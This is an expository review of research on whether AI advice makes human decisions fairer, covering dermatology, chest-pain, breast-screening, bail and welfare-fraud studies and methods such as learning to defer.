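A model that is equally accurate for every group can still help some patients more than others, even when the doctor favors none of them. The rash from Lyme disease is typically red or pink on light skin, but it can look brown, black or purple on dark skin. A doctor who has mostly seen red rashes may accept a correct suggestion at once for a light-skinned patient but doubt the same suggestion for a dark-skinned one.

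### How the doctor's errors combine with the model's

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, describe the result of assistance as a weighted average. Suppose doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and their error is the number of grades by which they miss. For each group of patients,

error with assistance = w × doctor's error + (1 − w) × model's error.

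The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the doctor's own judgment counts, and it can differ by group. The formula assumes that within each group, the assisted doctor's performance is at or between the levels of the doctor alone and the model alone.

In a hypothetical example, doctors working alone are off by 0.6 grades for group A and 0.8 for group B, while a model corrected for bias is off by 0.4 for both.

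| Weight on the doctor's judgment | Error, A | Error, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 for both groups | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.14, reversed |
| Model alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Assistance reduces the error for both groups in every case. But when doctors rely on the model mainly for group A, where they need it less, the gap between the groups grows from 0.20 to 0.34.

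Donahue and colleagues prove that if the doctor is more accurate than the model for one of the two groups and less accurate for the other, the gap with assistance cannot exceed the larger of the doctor's gap and the model's gap. This guarantee doesn't cover the example, where a fair model is more accurate than the doctor for both groups, even though that looks like the safest case.

A hospital may hope that doctors with the model will outperform both doctors alone and the model alone. If the model has the lower average error, this happens only when

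average of w × (doctor's error − model's error) < 0.

Doctors therefore have to trust themselves mostly where they are better than the model. This condition cannot hold if the model is better for every group or if doctors give it the same weight everywhere.

In one of the paper's examples, doctors working alone miss by 1.15 grades for one group and 0.35 for another of equal size. The model misses by 0.20 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. When doctors use the model, they give their own judgment a weight of 0.25 for the first group and 0.75 for the second, so their errors become 0.44 and 0.46. The average error, 0.45, is lower than both the doctors' 0.75 and the model's 0.50, and the gap between the groups almost disappears. However, the second group's error rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

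When a doctor and a model together do better than either alone, there must be a group for which the doctor is better than the model, and the model's advice cannot help that group. The proof shows only that this group doesn't gain, not that it does worse, as the paper's introduction says. A doctor who ignored the model completely for that group would do it no harm, though it is difficult to know exactly when to ignore a model. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules that turn two well-calibrated probability estimates into a yes or a no. Unless such a rule nearly always follows the same estimate, it will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two.

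How much assistance helps also depends on whether the doctor and the model make the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how a person's and a model's errors must be related for the two together to outperform either alone, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on real forecasting tasks. The overlap in errors could differ by group. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right in 60 of 100 cases in both groups. In group A the model is right in 30 of the 40 cases that the doctor gets wrong, but in group B it is right in only 10 of them. A doctor who accepted every correct suggestion and rejected every wrong one would be right in 90 cases in group A and 70 in group B, even though neither the doctor nor the model alone was more accurate for one group than the other.

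### Skin disease on light and dark skin

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested a fair model with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors saw photographs of skin diseases and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. They then saw the model's suggestion and could make it their first choice, add it to their list or ignore it.

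The researchers trained the model on 31,219 varied images because earlier work suggested that diverse data can narrow gaps in performance between skin tones. On the eight main diseases in the experiment, the model was right for 58 per cent of the images of dark skin and 56 per cent of the images of light skin. No doctor used an uncorrected version, so the experiment can show whether a fair model benefits groups equally, but not how much difference the correction made.

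With the model, the share of correct first diagnoses for these diseases rose from 27 to 36 per cent among dermatologists and from 13 to 22 per cent among primary-care doctors. Without it, both kinds of doctor were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The model widened this gap by 5 percentage points among primary-care doctors and had no detectable effect on it among dermatologists. Judging by these averages, primary-care doctors improved from roughly 14 to 25 per cent on light skin and from roughly 11 to 17 per cent on dark skin.

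The evidence for a contrast between the two kinds of doctor is mixed. The model's effect on the gap differed between them by a statistically significant 8 points for the full lists of diagnoses, but the 4-point difference for first diagnoses was not significant.

Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompted primary-care doctors to consider diseases that they did not know how to rule out on dark skin. Inexperience with dark skin seems to matter, since doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin even before any advice. When the model was wrong, doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, so the gap must have widened mainly because correct suggestions led doctors to fix fewer diagnoses on dark skin.

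The doctors worked from a single photograph, without a medical history or an examination, and received $5 or $10 for taking part. The model was also weak. It used a network design from 2014 and had an overall accuracy of 47 per cent. To simulate a better model, the researchers randomly changed 65 per cent of its wrong answers to correct ones, which raised its accuracy to 84 per cent. Primary-care doctors who used this version were 4 percentage points more accurate than dermatologists working alone.

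More accurate advice may also benefit groups more evenly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 153 primary-care doctors suggestions that were right about 79 per cent of the time. Correct first diagnoses rose from 11.5 to 33 per cent, and the gap between skin tones fell from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points. In an easier task, 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. With help from a model that the researchers had trained to perform about equally well on light and dark skin, their accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent and the gap fell from 3.3 to 1.7 points.

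The doctors' result is weak evidence, because neither their original gap nor the remaining one was statistically significant. Strikingly, though, the model they used had a gap of 5.6 points between skin tones in testing, compared with 2 points for the model that widened the gap in the earlier experiment. Xu and colleagues argue that accuracy explains the different results, and report that the 84 per cent accurate version in the earlier experiment also reduced the gap among primary-care doctors.

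The weighted average could explain this. The more doctors rely on a model for everyone, the closer both groups' results come to the model's own. Groh and colleagues found that doctors relied more on the better version, even for images where the two versions made the same suggestion. In those cases, primary-care doctors changed their diagnoses 61 per cent of the time with the better version and 54 per cent with the weaker one. The doctors learned the right answer after every image, so they could see how reliable the advice was. Doctors in a clinic who rarely learn the right answer might not rely more on a better model.

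A newer model may not help specialists much. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a test with 652 physicians in which a modern model outperformed less experienced clinicians but not expert dermatologists.

### Chest pain and a language model

In a randomised study of chest pain, giving doctors help from a language model benefited two groups of patients equally. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor describing symptoms. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they got help from GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT in 2023, and could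 then change their answer. For two of the questions they read a response prepared in advance, and for the other two they could ask the model whatever they liked.

Average scores rose from 47 to 65 per cent for the white man and from 63 to 80 per cent for the Black woman, about 18 points each. Goh and colleagues conclude that the assistance improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. The difference between the patients stayed about the same, at 16 points in the Black woman's favour before the advice and 15 points after. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in the other direction. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study may have behaved differently because someone was watching them.

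This result doesn't contradict the one on skin disease. The facts that mattered in the chest-pain case were the same whichever actor spoke, so doctors had no more trouble recognising good advice for one patient than for the other. GPT-4's recommendations also stayed the same when the researchers changed the patient's race or sex in their prompts. But with 25 doctors per patient and only one case, the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 points in how much each patient gained. It also had no comparison group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without help.

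The result also applies only to the model as it was at the time. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within a few days, when the correct answer was to send the patient to the emergency department.

Research has often tested newer language models without doctors. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 705 dental X-rays. All three changed some recommendations when the prompt mentioned the patient's race or sex, but the changes were small. On scales such as how invasive the treatment should be, the largest change was less than 6 per cent of one category's width. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses a similar design with four races and two sexes. Such audits can detect uneven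 advice, but they cannot show whether doctors would use the advice equally well for every patient.

### Breast screening in more groups of patients

Studies of breast screening cover far more patients, but they use specialised image-reading systems, not language models. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in everyday use in the United States. The system processed 208,891 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate*. Allegretto's *AI-driven workflow delivers equitable breast cancer care* reports that it increased cancer detection and reduced disparities linked to race and breast density. Wakelin works for DeepHealth, which makes the system, so independent replication would be valuable.

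In Britain, two people usually read each scan. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* used 306,839 past cases to estimate what would happen if AI replaced the second reader. Within the study's margin, the results were no worse than with two human readers for every age group, ethnic group and level of breast density. That rules out serious harm to any of these groups on the measures used, but does not show that they would all benefit equally. The system flagged 41.2 per cent of the scans of women whose cancer appeared only later, between screenings, and this share ranged from 33.3 to 46.8 per cent across groups. Because the cases were in the past, no radiologist had to decide whether to accept the system's result.

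### When everyone gains and the gap widens

In the skin-disease experiment, the model helped primary-care doctors diagnose both groups of patients more accurately, but the gap between the groups grew. The model made diagnosis more equitable if "more equitable" means better results for the worse-off group, but less equitable if it means a smaller unwarranted disparity, because patients with the same disease but from different groups now had less equal chances of a correct diagnosis.

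Withdrawing the model would narrow the gap again, but only by making diagnosis worse for everyone, including dark-skinned patients. The wider gap is therefore a poor reason to stop using the model, but it does justify finding out why the model improves doctors' diagnoses less for dark-skinned patients, given that it was about equally accurate for both groups.

The case is weaker where patients compete for something scarce, as borrowers do for a bank's limited funds. If a clinic has few urgent appointments, diagnosing light-skinned patients more accurately could leave dark-skinned patients worse off than before.

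The gap between groups can also shrink because results get worse for one of them. In Donahue and colleagues' example, the gap fell from 0.80 grades to 0.02, partly because doctors became less accurate for the group they had previously served well.

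## Whether explanations, training or dividing the cases can make joint decisions fair

A bank whose officers turn fair advice into unequal decisions has options besides removing them. It can explain the advice so that they know when to ignore it, send them only the cases they judge well, or change the procedure they follow. The argument for human review depends on at least one of these working, because Green objects that reviewers can't reliably do what oversight policies require.

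### Explaining the advice

The usual kind of explanation highlights the facts that contributed to the model's recommendation. An officer might then override a refusal that relied on the applicant's postcode and accept one that relied on missed payments. But explanations improve decisions only if they help officers tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that it did not. Their 600 lay participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning five pence for each right answer. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband" and "engineering".

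Six of the model's 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six errors matched gender stereotypes. Half of the women it labeled as teachers were professors, and half of the men it labeled as professors were teachers.

Participants who saw no explanations got 59.5 per cent of the answers right, and highlighting either gendered words or job-related words did not improve on that. But the highlighting did affect the gap in errors between women and men. Without it, participants mistook 41 per cent of the women professors for teachers and 22 per cent of the men, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

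The gap could shrink without any gain in accuracy because participants who saw gendered words became more willing to override the label "teacher" for any woman. Someone who overrides two more of these labels at random will, on average, correct one mistake and make another. Fewer women professors are misclassified as teachers and more women teachers are misclassified as professors, which brings both of the women's error rates closer to the men's.

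Participants who thought the model least fair overrode 52 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 31 per cent among those who thought it most fair. The ratio of right to wrong overrides was about the same in both groups. This is a problem for a bank with a group-blind model, because the model's explanations would never mention gender, so officers might trust it even where its advice reflects the stereotype through other facts.

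Showing people that a model uses race can also make them follow it. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), Wang, Liang and Yin asked online workers to act as travel agents and bid for rooms in New York. The analysis covers 459 of them. If a bid reached the host's hidden asking price, it succeeded and the worker earned half of what remained of the client's budget.

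Some workers had no model, while the others saw price predictions from one of two models, with or without colours showing how each fact affected the prediction. The researchers had trained one model to predict nearly the same spread of prices for Black and white hosts and the other without that requirement, so the experiment directly tests a fairness intervention.

Correcting the model nearly eliminated the racial gap in bids. With the uncorrected model, the median worker bid 8.2 per cent of the budget less to Black hosts than to white ones, or $16.40 on a $200 budget. With the corrected model, the difference was 0.4 per cent, or 80 cents. Workers without a model were also fairly even-handed, so the correction mainly prevented a bias that the uncorrected model would have introduced.

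Explanations made bids less equal. The median difference grew from 1.1 to 2.3 per cent of the budget across all listings, and from zero to 3.6 per cent for a pair of similar listings whose hosts differed in race. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers took the model's bias for a real pattern in the data. The pattern was in a sense real, since Black hosts in the data asked for less than white hosts with similar listings ($135 a night on average, against $162), and workers who wanted to maximise their earnings had a reason to use that information. In the experiment with biographies, by contrast, participants may have seen gender as a poor reason for calling someone a teacher. How people use an explanation seems to depend on whether they think the fact it highlights is a legitimate basis for the decision.

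### Telling people how biased the model is

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried a more direct explanation. Forty-eight American lay people made parole decisions about candidates with profiles adapted from the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. They decided some cases alone, some with a model's recommendation, and the rest with both a recommendation and a chart showing the size of the model's supposed racial bias and which group it harmed. The researchers simulated the model, making its recommendations right half the time for every group and generating the charts with random numbers.

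| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap in accuracy by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance at 60% accuracy | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that people decided significantly more fairly with the charts than alone, and marginally more fairly than with balanced advice only. The last row gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap, so luck alone can produce one. An unbiased person who judges four candidates of each race will often do better on one race by chance, and this happens less often with 16 of each. The balanced advice would shrink the gap further, because anyone who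 copied every recommendation would be right half the time for both races and have no gap.

The researchers report that a simulation they ran beforehand ruled out a problem from the unequal numbers of decisions. But the gaps they found are so close to what chance would produce that the improvement may not be real. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would help settle this. The charts also made the system harder to use, and its usability score fell from 73 to 65 out of 100.

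### Deciding which cases a person should judge

Learning to defer, the method that Madras and colleagues proposed, builds on an older one called rejection learning, which charges the model a fixed cost for each case it passes to a person. If the cost is 0.25, the model passes on every case in which its own chance of error is above 25 per cent. Madras and colleagues replace the fixed cost with the person's chance of error on that case, plus an optional charge for the person's time:

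- cost if the model decides = model's chance of error
- cost if the person decides = person's chance of error + charge.

Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about one applicant and the officer a 40 per cent chance. Rejection learning would pass the case to the officer, but learning to defer would leave it with the model. If the chances for another applicant are 20 per cent for the model and 5 per cent for the officer, rejection learning would leave the case with the model, while learning to defer would pass it to the officer. The system learns to predict outcomes and to choose who decides at the same time, by minimising the total loss over past cases.

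The system adds a further penalty for unfairness, equal to a number α times the gap between the groups' error rates. It measures this gap on the final decisions, whether the model or a person made them. For example, suppose each group has 20 applicants who would repay their loans but are hard for the bank's model to classify. The model would approve 14 in each group, while the officer would approve 16 in group A and 10 in group B.

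| Who decides the hard cases | Approved, A | Approved, B | Wrong refusals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 16 | 10 | 14 of 40 | 30 points |
| Model | 14 | 14 | 12 of 40 | 0 points |
| Officer for A, model for B | 16 | 14 | 10 of 40 | 10 points |

If α is small, the last arrangement has the lowest loss because it makes the fewest errors. Its loss is 0.25 + 0.10α, compared with 0.30 when the model decides every case. Once α is above 0.5, minimising the loss means leaving every case to the model. That closes the gap by levelling down, because two repayers in group A lose their loans and nobody in group B gains one.

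Under the last arrangement, only applicants in group A get human review. People who value such review because an officer can listen to someone's circumstances may object, even though group B's repayers do better with the model. Deferral patterns in a loan system could also leak demographic information, according to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), which presents a newer method with no explicit fairness requirement.

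Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers, some of them strongly biased and some inconsistent, and found that it could make the whole system more accurate and less biased. But Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that the method requires a human decision on every case in the training data. A company that uses a model to detect fraud might have analysts review only the hardest 5 per cent of purchases, so it has no human decisions on the rest. Extrapolating from the reviewed cases is risky because they are not typical.

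Leitão and colleagues list other obstacles. The method requires the true outcome of each case, even when the decision prevented that outcome, as when a bank refuses a loan. It may assign every case to the best analyst, who has time for only some of them. And because the model specialises in the cases it keeps, it can't give useful advice on the ones it passes on, or take them over when analysts are away.

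The method also assumes that people judge a case equally well regardless of which other cases they are sent. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They first ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using training data in which only about 3 per cent of the X-rays showed the target condition. When the methods passed about a tenth of all X-rays to people, they passed on between 38 and 48 per cent of those with the condition. The people reviewing them would therefore see the condition much more often than they would in the clinic.

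In a second study, 226 participants each sorted 150 images of galaxies into two types. Those given mostly one type were less accurate on that type, whichever it was. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. The study did not test judgments about groups of people. Still, if a bank's model is least certain about group B and refers mostly group B applicants to the bank's officers, the officers' past record may not predict how well they will judge the new mix.

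### A fairer division of medical images

Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, developed a method that, once trained, can be used without knowing a patient's group. They first train a shared network, giving extra weight to difficult images and to groups whose errors differ most from the overall pattern. They then train a separate classifier for each group, such as one for men and one for women. A "gate" assigns each image to one or more classifiers, a clinician or both, and another component combines their answers. The designer sets a minimum share of the work for the models.

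The gate often sends a case to the classifier for the other group. In a test on skin images where clinicians did half the work, this happened with about 30 per cent of the images that the gate sent to a single group's classifier. It did little harm, because each classifier also worked reasonably well on the other group.

Zhang and colleagues scored several methods on how well they separated diseased from healthy images. They averaged each method's score over different amounts of clinician involvement, then lowered it to penalize differences between groups. The table compares the new method with their version of Madras and colleagues' fair deferral.

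| Images and groups | Fair deferral: before and after the reduction | New method: before and after the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, by sex | 93.97 → 93.61 | 97.63 → 97.21 |
| Mammograms, by age | 91.95 → 88.57 | 92.91 → 89.70 |
| Chest X-rays, by race | 90.97 → 90.84 | 93.01 → 92.22 |

The new method has the highest final scores, and it came first on a fourth set of images. But its advantage comes mainly from accuracy. The deduction for group differences is about the same for both methods on skin images, slightly smaller for the new method on mammograms, and larger for it on chest X-rays (0.79 points against 0.13). These results are stronger evidence that dividing cases well can improve diagnosis than that it makes diagnosis more equal.

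The researchers simulated the clinicians by changing correct answers at random. These simulated clinicians were right 98 per cent of the time on skin images and 95 per cent on chest X-rays. On mammograms, they were right for 92 per cent of younger patients and 98 per cent of older ones. In the other sets they were equally accurate for every group, so the method had no human bias to work around there. Real clinicians' mistakes are also unlikely to be random, as the experiments on skin disease show.

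### Correcting a decision-maker's habits

In compliance-robust advice, people's existing decisions limit what a model may recommend. Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, instead use those decisions to work out what people should do differently. They train a small neural network to imitate the decisions of a hypothetical agency that gives out housing vouchers. They then add one unit, which may change the decisions only as much as needed to equalise a later outcome, such as finding a home. The unit's weights show which facts the agency should treat differently.

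In the simplest case, the agency gives vouchers to 60 per cent of majority applicants and 40 per cent of minority applicants, and nothing else affects who finds a home. The odds of receiving a voucher are 1.5 for the majority and 0.67 for the minority, so the extra unit multiplies the minority's odds by 2.25, which makes the two groups' rates equal.

Giving vouchers to both groups at the same rate does not give them equal chances of finding a home if landlords also discriminate. Suppose 80 per cent of majority applicants find a home with a voucher and 40 per cent find one without, while the figures for minority applicants are 70 and 30 per cent. If half of each group gets vouchers, 60 per cent of the majority and 50 per cent of the minority find homes. To close that gap while still giving vouchers to half the majority, the agency would have to give them to 75 per cent of minority applicants.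 This is closer to Green's substantive equality than to treating like cases alike, and a manager would have to decide whether it is the agency's job.

Ravishankar and colleagues tested the method on public data about credit, income and hospital stays, but generated the later outcomes. When these outcomes added to the existing bias, the method left a gap of 7.0 percentage points between men and women in the income data, while an older method that only equalises decisions left 12.0. In the hospital data, the gap between age groups was 0.1 points with the newer method and 5.4 with the older one.

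In the income data, the main correction needed was to the weight given to being a husband, which is specific enough to become a reminder on an officer's screen. However, in the run the researchers describe in detail, the method narrowed the gap by making favourable decisions less likely for husbands. That would help women only if it freed up something scarce for them. The study identifies what a decision-maker would have to change, but the researchers did not test whether a reminder would lead anyone to change it.

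### Changing the procedure

All the explanation experiments above used lay people, and the methods for dividing cases by group and for correcting habits relied on simulated people or existing data. Some evidence on procedure comes from working professionals, but most of those studies had another purpose.

One option is to have people record their own judgment before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which steps that forced people to think made them rely on advice more appropriately. The effect on fairness depends on whether the person or the model is fairer. In the earlier example, an officer who gave a fair model half the weight cut the gap from 20 points to 10. If judging first made that officer more attached to their original answer and reduced the model's weight to a quarter, the gap would be 15 points.

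Having people make their own judgment before they see the model's does not guarantee equal benefits. The gap between skin tones widened among primary-care doctors even though they had all given a diagnosis before seeing the model's. However, the experiment did not include doctors who saw the advice straight away.

Requiring people to give a reason for an override seems to have little effect if any reason is accepted. Kentucky's judges had to write only a couple of words, and they still overrode the recommendation about half the time. Allegheny County has a stricter rule, that a supervisor must approve an override, which may have helped to narrow the racial gap among high-scoring reports. But the county introduced the rule and the score together, so the rule's separate effect is unknown.

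A warning is a simple form of training, but the one in the European Commission's experiment did not make recruiters and bankers follow the biased model any less than the fair one. Among lay people, taking an implicit association test before screening CVs had a small and uneven effect. Neither resembles a course with practice on real cases, so we can infer little from these results about what longer training could achieve.

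Feedback might teach officers when to trust a model. In the study by Wang and colleagues, workers did not learn whether their bids had succeeded until the end, and once the model was gone, neither its bias nor its explanations significantly affected their bids. The researchers suggest that feedback or longer exposure might have led workers to learn from the model, which would be harmful if the model was biased. Among the primary-care doctors, the gap widened even though they saw the right answer after every image. A bank can't show its officers the right answer after every decision, because an officer who wrongly refuses applicants from group B would get no feedback on those mistakes unless the bank approved some of those applicants anyway.

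## How to test the fairness of joint decisions, and what the law asks for

A bank could measure the effect of correcting its model by randomly assigning loan applications to three conditions. A third would go to officers working unaided, a third to officers who see the uncorrected model's advice, and a third to officers who see the corrected model's advice. The bank would then compare final decisions and repayments by group across the conditions. Since the applicants in each condition would be alike on average, any large difference in decisions would have to come from the advice. The European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders used this design, but none of the field studies in courts or child protection did.

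An officer who handles all three kinds of application may carry habits from one to another. Assigning each branch to a single condition avoids this, but the bank then needs many branches, because a few strict officers could distort the result in a small sample.

### Splitting the final gap

The results would let the bank divide the gap in its final decisions into two parts:

final gap = gap in the model's advice + change made by overrides.

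The table does this for the bank's repayers, using the approval rates from the earlier examples.

| Share of repayers | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model would approve | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Change made by overrides | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Officers approve | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Corrected model would approve | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Change made by overrides | +5 | −15 | +20 |
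| Officers approve | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The correction cut the gap in the model's advice by 20 points. But overrides, which had narrowed the gap by 5 points under the old model, widened it by 20 under the new one, so the gap in final decisions grew by 5 points.

The bank can also check which overrides produced the gap. Suppose the corrected model recommended 30 of group B's 40 repayers, and officers refused 8 of those and approved 2 of the rest. In group A, it recommended 45 of 60, and officers refused 3 of those and approved 6 of the rest. Officers therefore refused 20 per cent of group B's repayers against the model's advice, compared with 5 per cent of group A's. That difference accounts for 15 points of the 20-point gap in repayers' approval rates, so the bank should review those refusals first.

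The split doesn't show that the corrected model made officers more biased. Officers working without a model left a gap of 25 points, so if they had ignored the corrected model completely, the split would have been 0 plus 25 with no change in their behaviour. The test therefore needs a condition without any model.

It also needs a lot of people. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 15-point gap from a 20-point one, the bank would need about 2,500 repayers from each group in each condition, or 10,000 for the two models alone.

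### A trial with bail decisions in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers ran part of this test in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender, and a separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

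A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, so the assignment was close to random. The scores made little difference overall. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge accepted a signature bond 74.8 per cent of the time without the scores and 74.4 per cent with them.

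*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the same cases to study accuracy. It counts a decision as wrong if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, or accepts a signature bond from someone who then causes trouble. Nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment makes it possible to compare errors.

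Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 cases and the judge releases 750 people on signature bonds in each. Without the scores, 190 of the 750 reoffend and 560 do not. With the scores, 170 reoffend and 580 do not. About the same number of people in each half would behave well on a signature bond, so if 20 more of them get one, 20 fewer must face unnecessary bail. Harmful releases also fall by 20, so there are 40 fewer errors in total. The method gives the change in errors but not their total number. It assumes that the scores affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

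In the real data, the scores did not significantly change the judge's errors overall or within any racial or gender group. The trial did not include decisions by the tool alone, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits for those. These limits still showed that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white people. As in Allegheny County, the human decision-maker seems to have been less harsh than the tool towards the group the tool scored higher.

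The evidence on disparities is much less certain. The trial's published counts give the following rates.

| Signature bond accepted | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| White | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Racial gap | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Gender gap | 5.5 points | 12.0 points |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the scores appear to widen the gender gap and have little effect on racial differences. Their analysis goes beyond these raw rates by comparing people who would respond to the judge's decision in the same way. The raw rates are imprecise. With a conventional 95 per cent margin of error, the racial gap could have changed by anywhere from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, and the gender gap by anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 15. The finding of "little effect"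 on race therefore means that the trial did not detect an effect.

Most of the change for women came from non-white women, a group of only 154. The judge required cash bail from 17 of the 81 whose cases were decided without the scores and 6 of the 73 whose cases were decided with them. Both papers present their results as preliminary because they cover 12 months of a 30-month trial.

The trial also tested only an ordinary tool, not one corrected for bias. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that researchers could add other AI systems as further conditions, and the bank's test would require only that addition. According to *Triage Score* (2026), researchers in another trial of the same tool, in Utah, can see all the information that judges had when they decided, so overrides are less likely to have reasons hidden from the researchers.

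### What override records can show

A bank that can't run a trial may still have records of what its model recommended and what its officers decided. If it also records each applicant's group, it can split the gap in approvals as in the table above. It can check whether officers refuse recommended applicants more often in one group, whether this happens in every branch, and whether officers give different reasons for similar cases.

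The records are much less useful for measuring how far the advice influenced anyone. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases where the printout was available and 69.9 per cent of cases where it was missing. Only the difference, 5.6 points, is due to the advice, so someone who saw only the cases with a printout might wrongly conclude that the judge relied heavily on the tool. Similarly, many recorded "overrides" are decisions that the judge would have made without a tool.

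Records alone also cannot show whether an override was right, because outcomes exist for only some applicants. They cannot isolate the effect of a correction either, because the mix of applicants may change around the time the bank replaces its model. The bank could fix this second problem at little cost by introducing the new model at randomly chosen branches first. Asking officers for their own judgment before they see the model's advice would show directly which decisions the advice changes, although judging first may alter how they use it.

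### Amsterdam tries a corrected model on live applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and, if it looks suspicious, sends it to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city built a model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and explains its analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

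Smart Check was group-blind. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city judged its fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. For the original model, this share was 17.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent for Dutch ones. Other measures gave different results. Of the applicants the model flagged, for example, 39.6 per cent of the Dutch and 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly.

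To correct the model, the city changed how much each past applicant counted in the training data. It gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities who had deserved investigation and to those with non-Western nationalities who had not, and less weight to the rest. In tests, this almost closed the gap between the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged. But it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

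In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed. The original model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, but the corrected model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than intended. Lighthouse Reports thinks this was because the cut-off was too low, since over half of the training cases deserved investigation while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of real applications. It has no firm explanation for the reversal, though chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22 per cent difference would mean wrongly flagging only about 18 more women than men.

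When the city tested its old procedure before the pilot, it found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Accounts conflict on whether the pilot allowed a comparison between the model and human screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces the MIT Technology Review article, reports that a person reviewed the same applications and that the model was no better at finding the ones worth investigating. Lighthouse says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

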